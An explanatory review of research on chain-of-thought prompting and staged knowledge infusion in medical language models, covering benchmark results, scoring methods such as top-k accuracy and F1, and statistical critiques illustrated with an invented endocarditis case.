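# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Stepwise Knowledge Infusion in Medical Language Models: Their Effect on Diagnosis

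## What do chain-of-thought prompting and stepwise knowledge infusion do?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a description of a patient, it can name a disease, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to make its diagnoses correct more often. One method, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, tells the model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. Another, knowledge infusion, gives the model medical knowledge that is not in the patient's case, such as a textbook passage on a disease. Stepwise knowledge infusion adds this knowledge in stages. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, reviewed the field up to mid-2024 and counted 278 studies that relied on prompting. Only 37 used CoT, while 194 just asked the question, without worked examples.

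### How a model arrives at a diagnosis

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Nothing in this process marks a word such as "endocarditis" as a conclusion rather than a likely next word. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* that this design does not naturally suit the multi-step inference that clinical work needs.

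Each token depends on all the text before it, so changing the text before a diagnosis can change the diagnosis. Even a short remark that contains no findings about the patient may be enough. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.9% of the cases in *Diagnosis Please*, a published quiz for radiologists. Accuracy rose to 70.2% when the prompt mentioned that the cases came from a quiz, and fell to 59.9% when it wrongly said they came from a primary care clinic.

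Written reasoning works through the same channel, except that the model itself produces the extra text. Once a sentence linking two findings stands on the page, diseases that fit the link become more probable continuations. A mistaken sentence can pull the answer off course in the same way. (Whether the reasoning really determined the answer in a given case is the question of faithfulness, which needs experiments of its own.)

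Reasoning also gives the model more computation before it answers. The model runs through its layers once for each token, so two hundred tokens of reasoning add two hundred passes. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named this as one attraction of the method and tested whether it explained the gains. On maths word problems, two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, wrote a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, and placing the reasoning after the answer did no better. On those problems, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer seem to have mattered. However, the row of dots was only as long as the equation for each problem, which is shorter than a written explanation, so the test did not fully match the computation, and it covered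 arithmetic rather than medicine.

### Ways of asking for an answer

Under direct answering, the model gives only its diagnosis, without writing out its reasoning first. Direct and CoT prompts can differ only slightly in wording. In *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight* (2023), the direct instruction for medical exam questions ends "please output the correct answer according to the question", while the CoT instruction includes "analyze it in a step-by-step fashion and deduce the correct answer".

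Giving a model such an instruction without examples is called zero-shot CoT. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used the phrase "Let's think step by step" and prompted the model twice. The first prompt elicited the reasoning. The second contained the question, the reasoning the model had just written and a cue such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", so the model's output became part of its input. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Diagnosis requires both stored facts and inference across several findings, so neither result predicts how CoT will affect it.

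Few-shot CoT puts worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, its reasoning and its answer, and the model continues in the same pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples for most of their maths tests. *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) applied the method to diagnosis with two examples.

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong by chance, because the selection rule may pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Self-consistency uses that randomness by having the model answer the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If *m* of *k* samples give a certain answer, *m*/*k* also estimates the model's probability for that answer. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, drew 100 samples per question from Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model, with five worked examples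 in the prompt. The most common answer was right on 60.2% of about 1,300 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, just over the pass mark of 60%.

Reasoning models write at length before answering, even when the prompt does not ask for it. Developers typically train them on worked reasoning and then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that meet some test, such as ending in the correct answer. Direct answering and CoT are therefore less distinct in these models, since an instruction to give only the diagnosis may shorten the visible reply without removing the reasoning. Adding a CoT instruction may also do little. In a study of surgical complications, *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, the instruction significantly improved general models but brought reasoning models only marginal, non-significant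 gains.

### Three routes for medical knowledge

Knowledge can reach a model through the prompt, retrieval or training. A person can write the knowledge into the prompt, for example as a list of diagnostic criteria that stays the same for every patient. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a search system to find passages relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The source may be a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, which is a database of medical concepts joined by labelled relations such as "disease causes symptom". *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) divides RAG into retrieval, fusion of the passages with the question, and reasoning over the result.

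Training works differently, because it alters the model. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write the difference compactly. Let *M* be the model, *x* the input, *θ* the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *K* a store of knowledge. Retrieval produces the output

*y* = *M*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *K*); *θ*),

where the search function *R* selects the relevant part of *K* and *θ* stays as it was. Training on material from *K* changes *θ*, or adds a small trainable module beside it, and the model then answers from *x* alone. Retrieved knowledge is easy to update but only as good as the search. Trained knowledge costs nothing extra when the model answers, but every update means more training, which can also damage what the model had learned before.

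Song and colleagues list a further category, prompt optimisation, which covers better instructions without any outside information. Telling a model to reason like a cardiologist does not count as knowledge infusion here. "Generated knowledge prompting" is a less obvious case. In *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, the model first summarises the main causes of acute chest pain and then applies its summary to a 60-year-old smoker with a normal electrocardiogram. The model writes the summary from its own parameters, even though it looks like a textbook passage, so the technique is related to CoT, and a gain from it would not be evidence about the value of outside knowledge.

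"Stepwise knowledge infusion" has no settled definition, and no study of diagnosis appears to use the exact phrase. *Knowledge Infused Decoding* comes closest in wording. It presents an algorithm that brings external knowledge into each step of text generation, but tests it on general writing tasks. *Towards knowledge-infused automated disease diagnosis assistant* uses "knowledge-infused" for a trained diagnosis model that incorporates a medical knowledge graph. Here the phrase means adding knowledge in stages, each for one step of the diagnosis or of the training.

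Several systems fit that sense under other names. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (2024), the model names candidate diseases, fetches an entry on each from a disease database and checks each against the patient's symptoms. *MultiDx* (2026) also lists suspected diseases, then compares them using several knowledge sources. A stage can also be a single step of reasoning. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues attached a small classifier to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. After each reasoning step, the classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance of a factual error. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system searches for passages on that step's content, inserts them and has the model rewrite the step. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, this was as accurate as searching at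 every step, with 72% fewer searches. In training, a stage is a phase of the curriculum. Ma and colleagues cite FineMedLM-o1, a model whose training moves from factual recall to multi-step deduction.

### One patient, four prompts

An invented vignette (a written patient case prepared for teaching or testing) makes the conditions easier to compare. A 42-year-old man has had fever and night sweats for ten days. His doctor hears a heart murmur that was absent a year ago and sees small, dark haemorrhages under three fingernails. The intended diagnosis is infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, usually on a valve. Fragments that break off the valve can lodge in small vessels, which would explain the haemorrhages.

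| Condition | What the prompt adds to the vignette |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | "Name the single most likely diagnosis. Write nothing else." |
| CoT | "Reason step by step from the findings, then name the single most likely diagnosis." |
| Knowledge only | Short passages on infective endocarditis, acute rheumatic fever and atrial myxoma (a benign tumour inside the heart), then "Name the single most likely diagnosis. Write nothing else." |
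| CoT with knowledge added in stages | Stage 1: "List three diseases that could explain the findings, with your reasons." Stage 2: a passage on each disease in the model's list, then "Compare each disease with the findings, step by step." Stage 3: a passage on how to tell the two best-fitting diseases apart, then "Reason step by step, then name the single most likely diagnosis." |

The knowledge-only prompt contains the words "infective endocarditis", so a model could simply repeat them, which is called echoing. A passage on endocarditis alone would have made echoing even easier. The staged prompt avoids this problem at first because the model must produce its own candidate diagnoses, but it is much longer than the other prompts and calls the model three times. If it does better than direct answering, the improvement could come from the reasoning, the knowledge or the amount of text, and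 separating these effects requires experimental controls.

*Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* is typical of published comparisons. It tested a plain question, a prompt with a reference guide, a prompt with explicit criteria and a chain-of-thought prompt. None of the four supplied knowledge in stages.

### Staged findings are not staged knowledge

All four prompts give the man's findings in full at the outset. A different kind of study presents some of them later, and might start with the fever, add the murmur after the first answer and add the nails after the second. Papers call this "stepwise" too, so it can be confused with stepwise knowledge infusion, which adds medical knowledge rather than findings. A finding describes this patient, such as "His blood cultures grew *Staphylococcus aureus*", while medical knowledge applies to patients in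 general, such as "*Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause of endocarditis".

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four models the medical history in 56 cases and asked for three ranked diagnoses, then supplied examination and test results and asked for a final one. Half the cases were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and half were relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. On the 28 rare cases, DeepSeek-V3 went from 9 correct to 20 and Doubao 1.5 from 10 to 22. These large gains came after the researchers added more information about each patient, but no general medical knowledge.

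*ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to licensing-exam questions. Doctors and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, split 1,238 questions into sections such as present illness, physical examination and laboratory results, and reviewers with medical expertise checked the output. Each stage has its own list of suspected diseases, so the benchmark can score a model before it has seen all the evidence. Neither study is evidence for knowledge infusion, because each stage adds information about the patient, such as laboratory results, rather than general medical knowledge.

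### How researchers score a diagnosis

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to grade, because a program can compare the model's letter with the key. Grading an open case requires judging whether two names mean the same disease. For the invented patient, "bacterial endocarditis" should probably count, but "heart infection" probably should not. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two blinded physicians graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. Wang and colleagues fixed the acceptable synonyms in advance, and their two blinded raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.950, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second language model can grade answers quickly and cheaply, but its errors affect the score. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, automated measures made up 66.8% of evaluations, human assessment 28.1% and grading by a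 model 5.1%.

When the model returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings, the score also depends on how far down the list the grader looks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases with the correct disease in first place, and top-*k* accuracy is the share with it among the first *k*. If the model ranks rheumatic fever first for the invented patient, endocarditis (the correct diagnosis) second and myxoma third, the answer counts as correct under top-3 accuracy but not top-1. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit by averaging 1/*rank* of the correct disease over all cases, so this answer would earn one half.

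The choice of *k* in top-*k* accuracy can reverse a comparison. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, human experts scored higher than the CoT prompt at top-1 (61% vs. 55%) but lower at top-3 (76% vs. 82%), with no overall difference in accuracy between the methods. Top-*k* accuracy also does not penalize wrong entries on the list. Choi and colleagues instead used the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's diseases that are in the reference list and recall *R* is the share of the reference list that the model found. Adding wrong diseases to the model's list lowers *P*.

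A multiple-choice score overstates how well a model can diagnose an open case, mainly because the correct diagnosis is among the options. Given endocarditis, influenza, psoriasis and iron-deficiency anaemia, a model can choose correctly for the man with the murmur by ruling out the other three, even if it could not have named endocarditis unaided. Guessing raises the score further. If a model can supply the diagnosis in a share *p* of cases and guesses evenly among four options in the rest, it scores *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Codex's score of 60.2% would then correspond to a *p* of about 47%. If it could always rule out two wrong options and guessed between the other two, *p* would be only about 20%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that models with very different abilities to name a diagnosis unaided could get the same passing score.

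A model's bias toward certain answer letters can distort its score on multiple-choice questions. Liévin and colleagues found that InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, picked C and D too often when answering directly and D too often with CoT. They saw similar patterns when they shuffled the options. A prompt that changes this bias could therefore change the score without changing the model's medical ability.

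Exam questions also arrive complete, with the relevant findings already selected. Choi and colleagues report that reasoning models that scored well on the original exam questions scored much lower on the staged version. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since F1 on a list of suspected diseases is stricter than accuracy at choosing one of four answers. Gains from CoT and knowledge infusion on multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect better choices between given diagnoses, and a doctor with an undiagnosed patient and no list of options cannot assume that those gains will carry over.

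## Does asking a model to reason step by step improve its diagnoses?

### Early results on exam questions

Researchers first tested CoT in medicine on exam questions, where it brought little benefit. In 2022, Liévin and colleagues compared a direct prompt, which ended "The answer is", with five zero-shot CoT instructions. On about 1,300 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, InstructGPT scored 46.0% with the direct prompt and an average of 46.1% with the CoT instructions. On about 4,200 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, CoT lowered the model's accuracy from 44.0% to 40.4%.

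Accuracy fell most, from 73.2% to 59.9%, on 500 yes/no/maybe questions about the abstracts of research papers. The prompt contains the abstract, so these questions mainly test reading and require much less recall than exam questions.

The wording of the instruction made little difference. On the licensing questions, "Let's think step by step" beat the direct prompt by 1.1 points, or roughly 14 questions, and adding "like a medical expert" brought no significant further gain. (Prompts that spell out a doctor's order of reasoning change more than this.)

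A doctor then read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of reasoning on licensing questions. The model had answered 34 of the questions wrongly. Of those 34 chains, 29 contained a reasoning error, 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge and 17 misread the question. Almost half never narrowed the options down to one. CoT may have helped so little partly because telling a model to reason cannot give it facts it lacks.

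Codex later passed the same exam, but it used worked examples and repeated sampling as well as CoT, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Liévin and colleagues found that, with a single sample per question, CoT was not competitive with direct answering for either model.

### 95 models on text from real patients

Text from real patient care is messier than an exam question, with abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant history. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from such text in nine languages. The tasks make up *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu et al., 2025), a benchmark with 138,472 test items. Of these tasks, 68 use health records and case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors.

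Each model received every task with a direct prompt and with a CoT prompt. The direct prompt ended with a required answer format and the words "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The CoT prompt included instructions to solve the task step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. A program then extracted and scored only the final answer. A model's overall score is its average across the 87 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

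CoT lowered the overall score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model under direct answering, fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Seven of the 13 belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

Wu and colleagues conclude that CoT hurts weaker models more, but this depends on how the loss is measured. They sorted the models into five groups by their score when answering directly. The average loss with CoT grew from 5.8% of that score in the top group to 9.9% in the bottom group, though one model, BioMistral-7B, lost 47% and accounts for much of the bottom group's average. The pattern disappears when the loss is measured in points. Averaging the published scores gives a loss of about 2.4 points in the top group and 1.7 in the bottom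 group, where direct scores were already lower.

The wording of the prompts does not explain the losses. The team wrote four more pairs of prompts and ran them on four open models. Including the original pair, CoT lowered the score in all 20 combinations of model and prompt pair, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

### What the failed reasoning looked like

To find out why CoT hurt, the researchers first examined the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o and three open models, they sorted each task's items by the number of words in the reasoning, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared the CoT score with the direct score on the same items. GPT-4o's CoT score was about 5% below its direct score in the group with the shortest reasoning and about 15% below in the group with the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a model with extra medical training, the gap grew from about 5% to 22%.

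Comparing the same items under both prompts rules out the simplest explanation, that hard cases produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, but it does not show that length causes errors. A mistake may instead lengthen the reasoning, because the model then has to reconcile findings that do not fit. The pattern reverses when different models are compared. The *BRIDGE* paper plots recent models with at least 30 billion parameters, and those that wrote more under the CoT prompt tended to score higher on English classification tasks.

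The second analysis asked whether the reasoning stayed close to the patient's record. A program called cTAKES picked out the medical concepts in the input, *C<sub>x</sub>*, and in the reasoning, *C<sub>r</sub>*. The researchers computed two measures:

overlap = |*C<sub>r</sub>* ∩ *C<sub>x</sub>*| / |*C<sub>r</sub>* ∪ *C<sub>x</sub>*|

coverage = |*C<sub>r</sub>* ∩ *C<sub>x</sub>*| / |*C<sub>x</sub>*|

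The invented patient has fever, night sweats, a murmur and haemorrhages under the nails. If the reasoning mentions only the fever, the murmur and endocarditis, it includes two of the four concepts in the record, so coverage is 0.5. The record and the reasoning contain five different concepts in total and share two of them, so overlap is 0.4. As either measure rose, scores improved under both prompts and the loss from CoT shrank.

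Coverage is desirable in a diagnosis, since a model that ignores the night sweats may miss the disease. Overlap is harder to interpret because naming the correct disease lowers it. Without the word "endocarditis", the same reasoning would have an overlap of 0.5. High overlap suits a task such as extracting every drug from a note, where anything absent from the text is a mistake, but diagnosis requires the model to add information that isn't in the text.

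Wu and colleagues also compared the words used in reasoning that led to right and wrong answers, excluding words copied from the input. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common before wrong answers, while names of diseases and treatments were more common before right ones. This suggests that models have trouble with laboratory values and shorthand, although tasks with many numbers may simply be harder.

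For the last analysis, OpenAI's o3 judged the reasoning and classified its errors. The analysis covered two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting death, all based on hospital records. The categories included hallucinations, which are claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports, omissions of important facts, and incomplete reasoning, which breaks off or does not justify its conclusion.

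| Error in the reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 of the judgments and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged in each category. The check gives less information about errors that o3 missed. One recurrent mistake was treating a patient's past condition as a current one. A diagnosis could then wrongly attribute a current fever to an infection that has already healed.

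These percentages describe the reasoning, not how often an error in it changed the answer. A model that answers directly shows no reasoning to inspect, so the same factual error could affect its answers unnoticed.

### How much of the loss concerns diagnosis?

Most of the benchmark tests skills other than diagnosis. Its eight task types include finding named items in a note, assigning billing codes, answering patients' questions and writing summaries. Diagnosis falls mainly under text classification. The headline losses are averages over all 87 tasks. *BRIDGE* also charts CoT scores by task type for 12 leading models, but its text classification scores combine diagnosis with other tasks, such as risk prediction.

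The average also combines accuracy, used for classification tasks, with ROUGE, used for summaries and answers to questions. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that the output shares with a reference text, so a model can lose points by phrasing a correct summary differently. We therefore can't read GPT-4o's loss of 3.5 points as 3.5 more wrong diagnoses per hundred patients. Its diagnostic accuracy could have fallen by more or less than that, or risen.

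Another difficulty is that some of the models reason under both prompts. DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 44.2 to 42.1, is a reasoning model, so it reasons even when given the direct prompt. Its two scores compare reasoning alone with reasoning followed by an explanation, and are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps.

The Qwen3 models allow a better test because users can switch their built-in reasoning, called thinking mode, on or off. The scores published by Wu and colleagues cover all four combinations of thinking mode and prompt. These are the five largest models with both settings (a few direct scores come from adding the published difference back to the CoT score):

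| Model | Thinking off, direct prompt | Thinking off, CoT prompt | Thinking on, direct prompt | Thinking on, CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

With the direct prompt, thinking mode raised every score in the table by 1.7 to 6.1 points, and three smaller models in the family also improved. With thinking mode off, the effect of the CoT instruction ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 0.7. Reasoning before the answer can therefore help on these tasks, and the losses came from the instruction to put the reasoning in the reply. Thinking mode relies on reinforcement learning and usually produces far more text than a CoT prompt, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

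One possible reason is the answer format. The scoring program needs the final answer in a set format, and after writing several paragraphs, a model may not follow that format or may run out of space. A correct diagnosis in the wrong format can score zero. In the *BRIDGE* paper, Wu and colleagues report that several smaller and medically trained models gave valid responses less often, which lowered their scores.

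A small share of unreadable answers would be enough to explain the lower scores. GPT-4o's score fell by 8% with CoT. This would happen if all its direct answers were readable and 8% of its CoT answers were not, assuming the unreadable answers were as good as the rest. CoT also lowered scores in the analysis of concept overlap, which included only models whose CoT answers were valid more than 90% of the time. But that threshold allows enough invalid answers to produce losses of this size.

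The error analysis gives some evidence against the format explanation for the stronger models. The judge's definition of incomplete reasoning included replies that broke off or lacked required fields, and at most 0.5% of replies from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B received that label. For MeLLaMA-70B the figure was 96.8%, which makes format a much more likely explanation. However, the three tasks in that analysis have simple answers, and an extraction task that requires dozens of labelled items leaves more room for formatting mistakes. Wu and colleagues do not report scores for only the items with valid answers under both prompts, which would settle the question.

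Worked examples had the opposite effect from CoT. With five random examples in the prompt and no instruction to reason, 91 of the 95 models did better than with the direct prompt alone, and GPT-4o rose from 44.2 to 52.6. Because examples show the model the expected format and labelling rules, this improvement suggests that many of the direct errors came from misunderstanding the task, which step-by-step reasoning does little to correct. The *BRIDGE* paper instead attributes CoT's poor results to a lack of medical knowledge and a higher risk of hallucination, but does not test this explanation against the others.

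### Comparisons limited to diagnosis

Studies that test only diagnosis are much smaller, and most find no clear effect. The largest, *Comparing the accuracy of large language models and prompt engineering* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, ERNIE and Llama-3 on 1,122 inpatient records from Peking University International Hospital. The records covered common and rare autoimmune diseases of the joints and connective tissue, along with other illnesses. An answer counted as correct if the model's top prediction included the first final diagnosis in the record.

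All four models scored between 81.8% and 82.9% without special prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting did not significantly improve their scores. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 82.4% to 85.9%, at an extra cost of about ¥4.54 per correct diagnosis.

With 1,122 records and an accuracy near 82%, a simple comparison of two conditions can detect a difference of about three percentage points. The result makes a large benefit from CoT unlikely, at least for these models, but the comparison could have missed a gain or loss of one or two points. A hospital might still care about a two-point difference, which would be about 22 patients.

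The results for GPT-4 Turbo are less informative because the test sets are small. *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* includes a preliminary experiment on two Chinese datasets of online consultations. Muzhi has 142 test cases and four possible diseases, and Dxy has 104 cases and five diseases. On Muzhi, the model diagnosed 84 cases correctly (59.2%) with the ordinary prompt and 87 (61.3%) with CoT. On Dxy, accuracy was 62.5% with both prompts.

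A net difference of three cases cannot reach statistical significance, even if CoT corrected three errors and introduced none. In the next part of the same experiment, the model could question a simulated patient before deciding. CoT again produced three more correct diagnoses on Muzhi, but this time one fewer on Dxy. It also led the model to ask fewer questions, with the average on Muzhi falling from 0.4 to 0.2 per case.

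*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* reports a larger gain. The study gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions and compared the model's answers with biopsies. Top-1 accuracy was 49% with direct answering and 55% with CoT, compared with 61% for human experts. Top-3 accuracy rose from 70% to 82%. However, the study reports no significant difference between the methods.

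That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the study's numbers. With 300 cases, a 12-point gain in top-3 accuracy would mean 36 more correct answers, which would be significant however the two prompts' errors overlapped. But the published test relies on four cases in which the two prompts gave different results. Four cases are 12% of the total only if the total is about 33, and all the reported overall accuracies also fit a total of 33. The tests therefore appear to use far fewer than 300 cases. With so few cases, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the prompts perform equally well, and the gain itself may be less certain than a sample of 300 would suggest.

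The CoT prompt also departed from usual CoT by telling Gemini to reason silently and show only three diagnoses with their probabilities, so the reply contained no written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and could have reasoned under the direct prompt as well. The study does report more reliable probabilities with the CoT prompt. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.291 to 0.238. The experts scored 0.152.

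### Asking for a rationale before the list of suspected diseases

The clearest gains appear on *ASCENT*, the benchmark that presents a licensing-exam case in stages. Choi and colleagues ran 305 test problems with two prompts. In one, they asked only for the diseases or body systems to suspect at that stage. In the other, they asked for a brief reason before the list. They scored the answers by F1.

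| Model | List only | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (thinking) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Four more models, which the researchers had trained from the two Qwen2.5 models, also improved. In all, 11 of 13 models did better when they gave a reason first. Qwen2.5-32B's gain is well outside the margin of error, but GPT-4o's gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

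The two declines may also be due to chance. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, and o3-mini scored 0.69 in the main results but 0.67 elsewhere in the paper with the same prompt and length limit. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are about as large as this variation between runs. There is therefore little evidence that stating a reason harmed DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, though it did not help them.

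For several models, much of the improvement came from listing fewer wrong diseases. GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.44 to 0.48 while its recall stayed at 0.54. For Qwen2.5-32B, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.54 and recall from 0.51 to 0.63. Giving a reason for each diagnosis may lead a model to leave out those it cannot support. Top-*k* accuracy would not have measured part of this benefit.

The list-only prompt did not forbid reasoning, so some models may have reasoned under both prompts, which could make the comparison understate the effect of reasoning. The prompts also contained the correct suspicions from every earlier stage and the reasons for them. A doctor with a new patient has no such record to give the model, so the result may not hold for new patients.

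When Choi and colleagues replaced the correct earlier suspicions with o3-mini's own, its F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10 when it gave only the list and from 0.69 to 0.09 when it stated a reason first. Stating a reason did not protect the model from building on an earlier mistake. In the list-only answers, the model went wrong at some stage in 275 of the 305 problems and never recovered at a later one.

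### Which tasks and models benefit

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, and each found a different result. CoT lowered its average on the 87 clinical text tasks by 3.5 points, made no significant difference on the hospital records from Peking, and came with a slight, uncertain rise on *ASCENT*. The studies nominally used the same model, so much of the variation probably comes from the tasks and how each study scored them.

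Asking a model to reason step by step most clearly helps when a general model without built-in reasoning has to produce a short list of suspected diseases from incomplete findings. This evidence comes from one benchmark, where the gain ranged from large for Qwen2.5-32B to negligible for GPT-4o. The oral diagnosis study also suggests a benefit for ranked lists, but its statistics are too unclear to add much support.

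The best estimate is that asking a model to reason step by step has no effect on how accurately it names a single disease from a full record or a consultation, or an effect too small for these studies to detect. This applies to GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and models of similar strength. The result was the same for InstructGPT on licensing-exam questions in 2022.

The negative results come mostly from tasks where the answer is already in the text or must follow a strict format, such as judging a research abstract, extracting items from a note or assigning a code. The Indian entrance exams are an exception because they test medical knowledge, and CoT still lowered InstructGPT's score on them. It is unknown how much of the loss on clinical text comes from bad reasoning and how much from answers that a program could not read.

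Built-in reasoning improved the Qwen3 models' performance on clinical text, and reasoning models took the top two places on *ASCENT*. Also instructing reasoning models to reason step by step had mixed results. It lowered the scores of most reasoning models on the 87 tasks, while on *ASCENT* it helped Qwen3 and made no clear difference to DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini. The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.2, which gained 0.04, so the results for later models could differ again.

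## Do prompts that follow a doctor's order of reasoning work better?

A plain CoT prompt does not specify the reasoning steps. Doctors learn particular sequences, such as listing the diseases that could explain a complaint and then ruling them out, and a prompt can prescribe one without adding medical knowledge. Researchers have measured no clear gain over plain CoT when the model works through the sequence in a single reply, and an older model got worse. Procedures that spread the steps over several calls to the model have done somewhat better, by four to six percentage points in the two clearest comparisons, but they also gave the model more computation and more text to work from.

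### Four medical strategies in one prompt

Savage, Nayak and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024). They took diagnosis questions from the later stages of the US medical licensing exam and removed the answer options, so the model had to produce its own diagnosis. Their five prompts all contained the same two example patients, but each prompt worked through them in a different style of reasoning.

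| Prompt | Steps it asks for | GPT-3.5 (518 questions) | GPT-4 (498 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CoT | Any step-by-step deduction | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | Match the findings to diseases that usually go with them | 48% | 77% |
| Differential | List possible diseases, then narrow the list | 38% | 78% |
| Analytic | Work out the underlying physiology or biochemistry | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Start from a prior probability and update it with each finding | 42% | 72% |

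GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the differential and analytic prompts than with plain CoT. None of the differences was significant for GPT-4. The confidence interval for its differential prompt runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 6.7, so a modest benefit is possible.

GPT-3.5 scored 31% without CoT, 15 points lower than with plain CoT. Some of that difference could be due to the two worked examples in the CoT prompt, which the other prompt lacked.

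Savage and colleagues had expected the medical prompts to do better. They suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from a doctor, it may reach its answer some other way and then explain it in the requested style, or the exam questions may not contain enough information for a higher score. Their second test, on 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), makes the last explanation less convincing. GPT-4 solved 38% of these cases with plain CoT, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it solved 34% with the differential prompt, and that difference was not significant either.

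The team had seen a hint of this result while developing the prompts. In trials with GPT-3.5 on 95 separate questions, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning without naming the steps worked better than prompts that named them. Prompts with a single strategy also worked better than prompts that combined several.

The Bayesian prompt has a more specific problem. Bayes' rule can be written as

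odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. One worked example concerns fat embolism, in which droplets of fat block small blood vessels, often after a bone injury. The example starts at a probability of 0.05% and raises it to 5% because the patient has petechiae (tiny spots of bleeding in the skin). That step implies a likelihood ratio of about 105, but the example never mentions a ratio or says where the percentages come from. The model learns to write down falling or rising percentages, not to calculate them.

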